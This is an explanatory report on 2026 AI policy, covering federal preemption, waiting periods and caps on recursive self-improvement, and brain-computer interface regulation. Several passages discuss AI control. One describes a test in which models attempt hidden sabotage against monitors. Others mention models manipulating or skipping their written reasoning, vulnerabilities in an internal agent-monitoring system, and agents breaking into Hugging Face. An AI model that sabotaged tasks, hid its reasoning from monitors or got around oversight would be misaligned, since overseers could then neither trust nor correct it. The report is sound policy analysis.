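A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which American lawyers call *preemption*. Supporters of preemption argue that companies train one model for the whole country, so fifty sets of rules would be wasteful and the strictest large state would effectively govern the others. California already has such influence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

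In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, it would preempt new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

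Anthropic had also asked for "surgical" preemption, but its leaked draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set standards either, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups urged Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go further. The three current bills take that approach. Maloy, whose home state of Utah has its own AI programme, wanted to leave room for state safeguards.

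A federal minimum allows some duplication, but much of it adds little work. If Washington required a risk report every three months and California required one every month, a company could send the same document to both when the dates coincided. The laws would conflict if a state required a company to publish security details that federal law required it to keep secret. Congress could override state law in such cases without preventing states from demanding more tests.

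If a federal law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay overrode state law on the day it passed, developers' duties to report incidents under California and New York law could end 18 months before the federal replacements began.

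## Speed limits on AI that improves AI

Audits and licences usually apply to one model at a time, so a company could pass every audit and still lose control if each model helped build the next one faster than people could study the last. In the autumn of 2026, several companies and legislators therefore proposed limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He feared this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The Hugging Face break-in added to his concern. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

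Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter warning that companies could be close to automating AI research. The signatories wanted governments to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it.

### Partial automation and full RSI

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full RSI, which he thinks AI cannot do yet but may be able to do soon. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try it.

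While automation is partial, people still choose the research questions and judge the results, which slows the work but gives them a chance to notice problems. Under full recursive self-improvement (RSI), a fault in one model could pass to its successor with nobody in between to catch it. A speed limit is meant to take effect between these two stages, so regulators need to know how far automation has gone.

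### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

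The team compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

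METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress were now 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure of the 80%.

The assessment is good evidence of partial automation, but AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described only "signs of life". The scores also come from well-specified tasks, on which the best models have little room left to improve. Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

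Evidence that AI research has sped up does not show whether it will keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but does not think an intelligence explosion has to follow. Better models supply more research labour, but that labour still needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic's twofold speed-up suggests that computing power has not been a tight constraint so far, but it could become one.

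In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A company that judges its own progress to decide when a limit applies may notice an acceleration late, even if it is honest.

### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

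OpenAI instead measured the share of research tasks that its agents finished without human help. It sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. OpenAI published its second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
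|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. They understate progress if researchers assign harder work as agents improve. Researchers may also assign only tasks they expect an agent to manage, in which case the rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform on the rest of the research.

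A success rate of 46% is still far from full RSI. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row to succeed on the first attempt, an agent would finish about one project in 2,400, or about one in eleven at a success rate of 79%. Retrying improves these odds, but only if agents recognise their own failures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures from the summer, agents did 3.1 workdays of research for every human workday, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Researchers delegated very little high-level planning.

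### Waiting periods

Amodei's main proposal is a legal waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer produces a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", nobody could use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially.

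Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 and 60 days to commercial pressure and reports that Anthropic may extend the wait over time.

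The pledge is also narrower than the proposed law because it covers only what Anthropic does with the model. If the company released a model on the third day, a rival could use it for AI research on the fourth. Under either the pledge or the law, researchers could keep using older models and could use the new one for safety work.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research, are moving to safety and security work.

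Willison (2026) describes a simpler idea on his blog. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. In theory, this would stop progress at the frontier. But a rival might use the model to overtake the leader, which could then use the rival's model to catch up. The scheme would slow the race only if overtaking took longer than staying ahead, and every leader would have to let its competitors use its best model.

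### How much delay six waits would cause

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström roughly calculated how much delay Anthropic's pledge could achieve. He assumed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control and that no progress would happen during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

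These totals are upper limits, because research continues during a wait. Suppose a laboratory does research two thirds as fast with its older model as it would with the new one. In a 60-day wait, it does the research that would take 40 days with the new model. Each wait therefore delays its research by 20 days, and six waits delay it by 120.

| Length of each wait | Total of six waits | Delay if the older model works at two thirds of the pace |
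|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days |

A waiting period delays research more when the new model is much better than the old one. A 60-day wait would delay research by 54 days if the new model made research ten times as fast, but by only about five days if it made research 10% faster. This is useful because people most need time to examine the largest jumps.

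The real delay could also be shorter than in the table. Researchers could plan experiments during the wait and run them all as soon as it ended. A company that would have spent 14 days testing a model before giving it to its researchers would lose no time by promising to wait 14 days.

Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, used a more detailed model of AI progress. It predicted that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delays were about two and four weeks respectively. The estimates for the longer waits generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. All of these estimates are highly uncertain.

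The project's estimate for the pretraining delay is much lower. Delaying the run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues, so researchers can keep finding better methods and use them in the January run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay could halve that lead while hardly changing when the industry reaches a dangerous level. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic may gain from better security and alignment, its stated reasons for the delay.

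### The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI do more than enforce a waiting period. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities or the inputs to its research grow, and require human oversight.

A limit on how fast capabilities improve would address the danger directly, but it would be hard to enforce with present measurements. If the government allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the old rate, METR's best estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, would be over the limit. But the confidence interval starts at 1.5, and some other analyses gave figures as low as 1.1, so the company could argue in court that nobody had shown a breach. Legislators could avoid this by specifying the index and the method of analysis in advance, although developers would then have a reason to train models to score badly on that index.

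Inputs such as computing power are easier to count. Lifland and his colleagues favour caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, partly because these do not depend on contested judgements about whether a model is safe. However, better methods can make up for scarce compute. If a rule let research compute grow by 50% a year and efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, effective compute would still grow ninefold a year. Growth would probably be slower than this, since researchers find more efficient methods by running experiments, which also use compute.

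At OpenAI's August ratio, a researcher who checked everything the agents did would have to review about three days of work every day. Under the Act, as under OpenAI's proposed triggers for human review, the difficulty would therefore be choosing which decisions need human oversight.

### OpenAI's cap on capability relative to people

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

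A second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they passed each new capability threshold. The first test would be monitorability, or whether people can tell what a model is doing and detect misbehaviour. For example, examiners could have each model attempt hidden sabotage in 200 tasks and require the company's monitors to catch 90% of the attempts. If the monitors caught 190 attempts by the current model but only 150 by its successor, the company would have to improve its monitoring before going further.

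The education technology writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's essay, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the cap itself, because an evolving limit without an agreed number cannot stop anyone. Perplexity would be a poor basis for that number, and any single number would hide uneven abilities, such as the gap between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's own task data.

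The monitorability test could have more effect, and perhaps soon. Kahn reports Pachocki as saying that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning steps it writes out as it works. Advanced models can manipulate those steps, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If OpenAI applied a strict test to its own models, it might have to slow down before any cap relative to people forced it to.

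### Whether the limits are too weak or too costly

Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days almost worthless. He compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He thinks there may be far fewer than six generations, so the pledge might gain even less than 84 days. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

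Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he believes people can build powerful AI safely. He presents the 14 days as a small first step. Lifland agrees that practising the technique has some value and expects the delay to be modest but not negligible.

Amodei's own reasoning supports longer waits. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Even on Häggström's generous assumptions, 14-day waits would add up to far less than a year. Waits of 60 to 90 days could in theory gain a year, but the AI Futures Project estimates five months at most. The law would provide the time Amodei wants only if an agency used its power to lengthen the waits.

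The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would not be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that this probably requires an international agreement because America's lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

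The main argument against doing more is the fear of losing to rivals. A US law would ease much of this fear within the country, because every developer there would have to wait. A voluntary pledge would not require rivals to wait, and a company that waited alone for 90 days after each model might soon fall behind the frontier. The day before Amodei's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

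A domestic law would not bind foreign developers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Suppose the lead is six months and China does not slow down. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, waits of 60 to 90 days would use up about two months of that lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The United States could probably adopt waits of that length without losing its lead, but much longer ones would require China's cooperation or a larger lead.

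Some people also want rapid progress for safety reasons. Pachocki wrote in September that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defensive systems. A waiting period mostly avoids this objection, because a laboratory could use its new model for defence and alignment work from the first day. But the same skills improve both safety and capabilities, so breaches would be easiest to hide under this exception.

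### How an inspector could detect a breach

Inspectors could not tell from test scores whether a company had ignored a waiting period. If a 14-day wait changes the pace of research by only a few days, that is far too small an effect to measure with an index as imprecise as the one METR used. They would have to look inside the company, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

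She would first need to know when the wait began. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and may continue reinforcement learning for months. A company could let agents built on an unfinished version do research, then start the 14 days when it declared training complete. A law could prevent this by starting the wait when any version first scored a set amount above the previous model, and by banning research use before then. The law would also need to add up small gains, because if it covered only jumps of five points on an index, a developer could make three jumps of four points without waiting.

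The inspector could then compare the company's server records with its list of research projects. If 1% of the new model's tasks were forbidden capabilities research, a random sample of 300 tasks would include at least one forbidden task about 95% of the time. But she would have to recognise it. A task labelled "improve the monitoring system" might also make training more efficient, so she would need to see the resulting code and ask which teams later used it.

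Indirect use is harder to trace. The new model could write thousands of practice problems during a permitted safety project, and a few days later the company could use them to improve an older model that is allowed to do research. A good rule would cover the new model's outputs too. No inspector could stop a researcher from remembering a useful idea the model suggested, but large-scale automated research needs many agents and experiments, which leave records of computing use.

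Those records are useful only if they are complete and the inspector can see them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems. During the METR assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A voluntary evaluator has to accept such a decision, but an inspector enforcing a waiting period would need a legal right to finish the check.

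## Brain–computer interfaces and human enhancement

Waiting periods slow AI down so that people can keep up. Kurzweil and Elon Musk hope instead to speed people up by linking their brains to computers through a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance explains that Silicon Valley uses the title phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

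### What implants can do in 2026

Few people have brain–computer implants. Neuralink reports more than 30 participants. The first, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, eight years after an accident paralysed him from the neck down. Synchron threads its device into the brain through a blood vessel, without opening the skull. According to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), ten people have the first version, and one of them has used it for more than five years.

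*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough account of daily use. The participant is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound he is attempting. A language model turns the sounds into likely words from a 125,000-word vocabulary, and a larger model then ranks the candidate sentences.

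He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. The table compares his speed with speeds from two reviews, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* and *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

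| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Speech implant, everyday use at home | 56 |
| Speech implant, vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 |
| Speech implant, 50 set phrases | 90.9 |
| Natural conversation | 160 |

When the man with ALS repeated sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99% of the words right. In his own conversations, it got 53% of sentences completely right. He corrected another 13%, rated 26% as mostly correct and rejected or left unrated the remaining 8%. The equipment filled a cart and was connected to him through wires in his skull. Carers took about 20 minutes to set it up each day.

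The paralysed man could also move a cursor by imagining hand movements. On a grid of small squares, he selected targets at 2.9 bits per second with the implant and 0.8 with a camera-based eye tracker, which requires no surgery. With larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the implant.

### The distance from a merger

The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per letter. By that estimate, the man with ALS was sending about six bits per second at 56 words a minute, far short of the 100 that Vinge thought would help stroke victims. He produced almost two million words in total, which a language model writing 100 tokens a second could match in a little over seven hours.

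Information also travels mostly one way. The speech and cursor implants in these trials carry a person's intentions to a computer, and the person reads the answer on a screen. Other devices stimulate the brain, for example to reduce tremor or produce a sense of touch, but none delivers an AI's reasoning as a thought. Kurzweil's tiny robots would have to do that for billions of brain cells at once. The trials are good evidence that BCIs can restore speech, but they provide little evidence about whether a merger with AI is possible.

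### One implant through the FDA

In the United States, a permanent brain implant like Neuralink's falls into the highest-risk class of medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve it before sale. The process has five main stages:

1. The company tests the implant on the bench and in animals. It checks, for instance, that the materials do not poison tissue.
2. The FDA grants an investigational device exemption, which permits a small first study in people. Neuralink obtained one in 2023.
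3. A larger *pivotal trial* measures safety and effectiveness. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had let it start such a trial, called LINK, for which people with ALS may be eligible.
4. The company applies for premarket approval, and FDA reviewers weigh the implant's benefits against its risks.
5. After approval, the company must report serious faults and get permission for significant changes.

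Neuralink is at the third stage, and Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval. China's regulator moved sooner, registering an implant called NEO in March 2026, and a Shanghai hospital carried out the first commercial operation in July, according to Liu Qiyu (2026) in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*. NEO picks up signals from outside the brain's protective membrane and uses an external device to help people with impaired hands grip.

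The FDA controls small details of a trial. The man with ALS could use his implant only with a researcher present until day 281, when the agency approved a change. His average use then rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. In October 2026, the Texas company Paradromics needed permission to recruit people who lived more than four hours' drive from a trial site.

Small trials can miss serious risks. If none of 30 participants suffered a particular complication, its true rate could still be almost 10%. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies are hard to compare because they count exposure differently, sometimes include the same patients and often lack long-term follow-up. Hardware can also fail late. In November, Synchron stopped enrolling patients in a trial of its second-generation implant because of a problem with the lead that connects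 the electrodes to the electronics. The company had found no safety hazard, and the FDA had not ordered the pause.

Software that keeps learning is harder to fit into this system. The decoder in the home study retrained itself during use, so the version running in December differed from the one researchers had tested in January. The FDA can approve a plan for certain changes in advance, but *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) still treats continual learning as an unresolved problem and expects companies to prefer fixed versions for now.

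### Healthy users and consumer headsets

If a company wanted to sell a speech implant to healthy office workers, American law would still treat it as a medical device, because the legal definition includes products intended to affect any function of the body. But the statute requires the FDA to weigh "probable benefit to health" against the risk of injury, and the agency's main guidance on implanted BCIs covers patients with paralysis or amputations. There is no settled way to weigh a better memory or faster writing against that risk.

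With present implants, a 1% risk of a serious brain bleed may be acceptable to someone who would go from speaking six words a minute to 56. A healthy person can already speak 160 words a minute, so the implant would carry the same risk and offer a slower way to speak.

Deciding whether to approve a better brain implant for healthy people would be difficult, though regulators have precedents. The FDA approves breast implants and laser eye surgery for healthy people, and counts their satisfaction as part of the benefit. That approach works poorly if the benefit is competitive. Suppose a brain implant makes lawyers 20% faster. The first to get one gains clients, but once every lawyer has one, nobody has an advantage and all have accepted the surgical risk. The FDA assesses risks and benefits for the individual patient and doesn't account for this competitive pressure.

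Healthy people may get brain implants before any regulator decides whether to allow it. American doctors can generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, although companies are not allowed to advertise those uses. A surgeon could therefore put an implant approved for ALS into a healthy person. Paradromics already says it wants to "restore and enhance" human capabilities.

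Headsets that read brain signals through the scalp often avoid device regulation. The FDA does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products sold only for general wellness. A company probably needs no approval for a headset it advertises as an aid to concentration, but it does need approval if it advertises the same headset as a treatment for attention deficit disorder. The European Union regulates equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull as a high-risk medical device even when the seller makes no medical claim, but this rule does not cover headsets that only read signals.

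Headsets pose little physical danger, so light safety rules are reasonable. Privacy is the bigger concern. American health-privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but generally not companies that sell headsets. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, examined 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data with no meaningful limits.

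### Standards for BCIs

Technical standards could help regulators compare devices, but work on them is at an early stage. SC 43, the international subcommittee for BCIs, follows the same slow process as its AI counterpart. Its first standard, ISO/IEC 8663, defines vocabulary. IEEE working groups have taken on terminology, the reporting of research on neural implants, and responsible design.

China has moved quickly on standards for medical BCIs. In September 2026 it issued a standard for devices that use AI to process recordings from the scalp. Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026) describes it as the first for such devices. The standard, which takes effect on 1 September 2027, sets out how developers should collect, label, store and test their algorithms' training data. Two earlier Chinese standards cover terminology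 and tests for implants that stimulate the brain in response to its signals.

Good training data should make a decoder more accurate, and common terms would address some of the problems that Tu describes, but regulators can't use either to decide how much risk a healthy buyer may take. A useful next standard would measure how faithfully a speech implant reproduces what its user meant to say, since companies now report accuracy under very different conditions.

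### Neural-data laws and international recommendations

Most of the rules written specifically for neurotechnology concern data and consent.

| Instrument | Main content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation (2019) | Nine principles, including safety assessment and protection of brain data | In effect but not binding |
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Consent, mental privacy, and limits on use at work and by children | Adopted in November 2025; not binding |
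| Chile's constitution | Requires the law to protect brain activity and the information it yields | In force since 2021 |
| Laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | Extra privacy protection for neural data | In force, in Connecticut since July 2026 |
| US MIND Act | A study of neural data by the Federal Trade Commission | Introduced in September 2025; lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
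| China's device principles | How to classify and name medical BCIs | Issued in June 2026 |

UNESCO's text is the most specific of the international documents. It advises against non-medical use by children and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. It also covers other measurements, such as eye tracking, when they are used to infer a mental state. But governments can ignore it, and the United States, home to several leading implant companies, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

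Chile's is the only one of these rules that a supreme court has applied. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the constitutional change, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and found that the company stored his brain recordings in its cloud. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized data before using it for research. In August 2023 the court held that accepting a product's terms was not the same as agreeing to take part in research. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. A bill with more detailed rules passed the Chilean Senate in 2021 but stalled in the lower house.

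The differences between American state laws on neural data could decide a case. Suppose a headset company records brain signals to give its customers a daily concentration score. Connecticut requires the company to get consent first. California lets customers limit what the company does with the data if they ask. Colorado's law might not apply, because it covers such data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. If another company estimated concentration from typing speed, none of these neural-data rules would cover it, although its customers might be revealing just as much.

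The MIND Act would have the Federal Trade Commission report on gaps in the law and recommend a framework, but Congress would have to enact that framework to fix these differences. Starting with a report is defensible for the same reason that disclosure came before binding rules for AI, though companies would have no new duties in the meantime.

China's rules deal more with products than with privacy. *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that the June principles explicitly classify invasive and implanted devices. China's 2024 ethical guidelines allow limited research on enhancing attention, sleep or memory in healthy people, if it has a clear benefit and is strictly supervised.

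### Neurorights and the case for existing rights

Supporters of *neurorights* want human-rights law to protect the mind explicitly. They argue that older rights protect what people say and do, and that lawmakers could take privacy of thought for granted because nobody could breach it. Most proposals include mental privacy, personal identity and agency (control over one's own decisions), and some add fair access to enhancement.

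The argument is strongest on privacy. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University decoded sentences that participants with implants only imagined saying. They could also pick up some inner speech they had not asked for, such as silent counting. Decoding was far less accurate than for attempted speech. The researchers also showed that a participant could keep the decoder locked until they thought of a password, but such a lock protects people only if companies have to include it.

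Critics reply that existing rights already cover these threats. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and gives absolute protection to freedom of thought. European data-protection law restricts the use of health data, and the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, with recitals that mention brain–machine interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz has argued that inventing rights for each technology devalues human rights, and that courts should work out how existing rights apply to the brain. The Emotiv ruling supports both sides, because the judges relied on both the new constitutional text and older law about consent to research.

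### An implant that completes sentences

An implant whose AI finishes the user's sentences is a difficult case for both positions. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that an AI that predicts continuations becomes a "co-author", and *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes the result as shared control. Some control is already shared. In one trial that Khajehnejad and colleagues list, software working directly from brain signals got 25.6% of words wrong, and a language model's revisions reduced this to 19.4%. The model made the text more accurate by relying partly on what people usually say.

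Suppose a doctor asks a woman with ALS whether she wants a ventilator. She tries to say "I don't want it yet" through a brain–computer interface. The decoder picks up only the first four words, and the AI finishes the sentence with "any more" in a synthetic copy of her voice. She is too tired to correct it, and the doctor records a refusal. The company that provides the interface also stores her brain signals and every suggestion she has rejected.

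In Europe, existing law deals fairly well with the stored data, since the company would normally need her explicit consent and might have to erase the data on request. In the United States, her protection would depend on her state and on whether a hospital or a company held the recordings. A right to mental privacy could fill the gap there, but so could an ordinary federal privacy law.

Existing law also covers much of the mistake about the ventilator. A careful doctor should confirm such an important decision, and the woman or her family might sue the doctor or the manufacturer. But they would have to prove what she had meant to say, and perhaps only the manufacturer has the recordings that could show it. A right to agency would not solve that problem unless it came with a duty to keep those recordings and hand them over.

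Gradual harm is the hardest to address. A user of a brain–computer interface who accepts its suggestions for a year because they are quick may come to sound blander and more agreeable than she used to. No single sentence injured her, so she has nothing to sue over. Neurorights describe this as a loss of identity, but they don't specify how much change is too much. She may also prefer the faster system, in which case forbidding it to protect her agency would reduce her agency.

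Specific duties on the manufacturer would help her more than a new right or a general appeal to old ones. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend that interfaces distinguish decoded words from inferred ones, make corrections quick, let users turn prediction off, and require confirmation before uncertain or important statements. The first of these features would have marked "any more" as a guess on the doctor's screen. The best argument for neurorights is that a constitutional text like Chile's may prompt legislators to write such duties into law, though they can do so without one.

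### Whether merging would keep people in control

Musk has presented Neuralink partly as protection against AI, on the reasoning that people who merge with it will not be left behind. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
2. People cannot control systems whose work they cannot follow.
3. A fast enough link between brain and computer would let them follow it.
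4. The decisions of a person joined to an AI would still be that person's own.
5. Neither attackers nor the AI itself could take over the link.
6. Enough people would have the link in time.

The first premise is widely shared among AI developers, and the second is plausible, though people do control some things they don't understand by relying on institutions and trusted experts. The harder problem is the speed of human thought. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and behaviour run at only about ten bits per second, however much information the senses take in. If they are right, the brain is the slowest part of the system, and a faster connection to a computer would not change that. An implant that doubled the rate at which an engineer could review an AI's work would be valuable today but would hardly matter once the AI worked a hundred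 times faster.

The AI could do the fast thinking and pass its conclusions to the person, but then the fourth premise becomes doubtful. The woman with ALS could see the words on her screen and reject them. If an AI's suggestions arrived as thoughts, she might not be able to tell them from her own. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that users and decoders already adapt to each other, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement came from the person or the software. When an AI system is separate from its user, the user's coworkers can inspect it, switch it off and offer a second opinion. A merged person would lose much of that outside check, so merging could weaken control even if the link worked perfectly.

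Security is a further weakness. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers to fix a flaw that intruders could have used to drain the batteries or change the pacing. An attacker who took over a speech implant could steal private data or make it say things the user didn't intend, and one who took over an implant that stimulates the brain might cause more harm. Engineers can contain a dangerous computer by disconnecting it, but a link to a powerful AI is useful only while it is connected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can already find and combine weaknesses in other people's networks.

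The last premise is about time and access. Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial, while Hobbhahn told senators that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Surgery is also slow to expand. If 1,000 hospitals each gave implants to 1,000 people a year, reaching 1% of the world's population would take 80 years. A device that needed no surgery, such as the one Kurzweil's new company hopes to build, could spread much faster if it worked.

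If only the people who supervise AI needed implants, the timetable would be easier to meet, but a few thousand enhanced people would control AI on behalf of everybody else. Vinge worried about such an elite. Cost and the shortage of specialist hospitals already limit who can join a trial. Governments could subsidise access, but they could not make it equal within a few years.

Enhancement could also loosen limits on the speed of AI development, such as OpenAI's proposed cap on superintelligence, which would rise as people became more capable. If a regulator measured people's abilities by testing the best enhanced engineers, a few hundred implants could raise the cap for everyone, including the billions who had none. Tying the cap to what an ordinary unenhanced adult can understand would prevent this.

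## International bodies and agreements short of a treaty

Licences, waiting periods and caps tied to what ordinary people can understand would apply only in countries that adopted them. A binding treaty could extend such rules across borders, but treaties often take years to negotiate. Scientific panels, shared tests, trade rules and political declarations can start sooner, and governments tried several of them in 2026.

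### Four kinds of institution

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, grouped the jobs an international body might do into four models.

| Model | What it would do | Usual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
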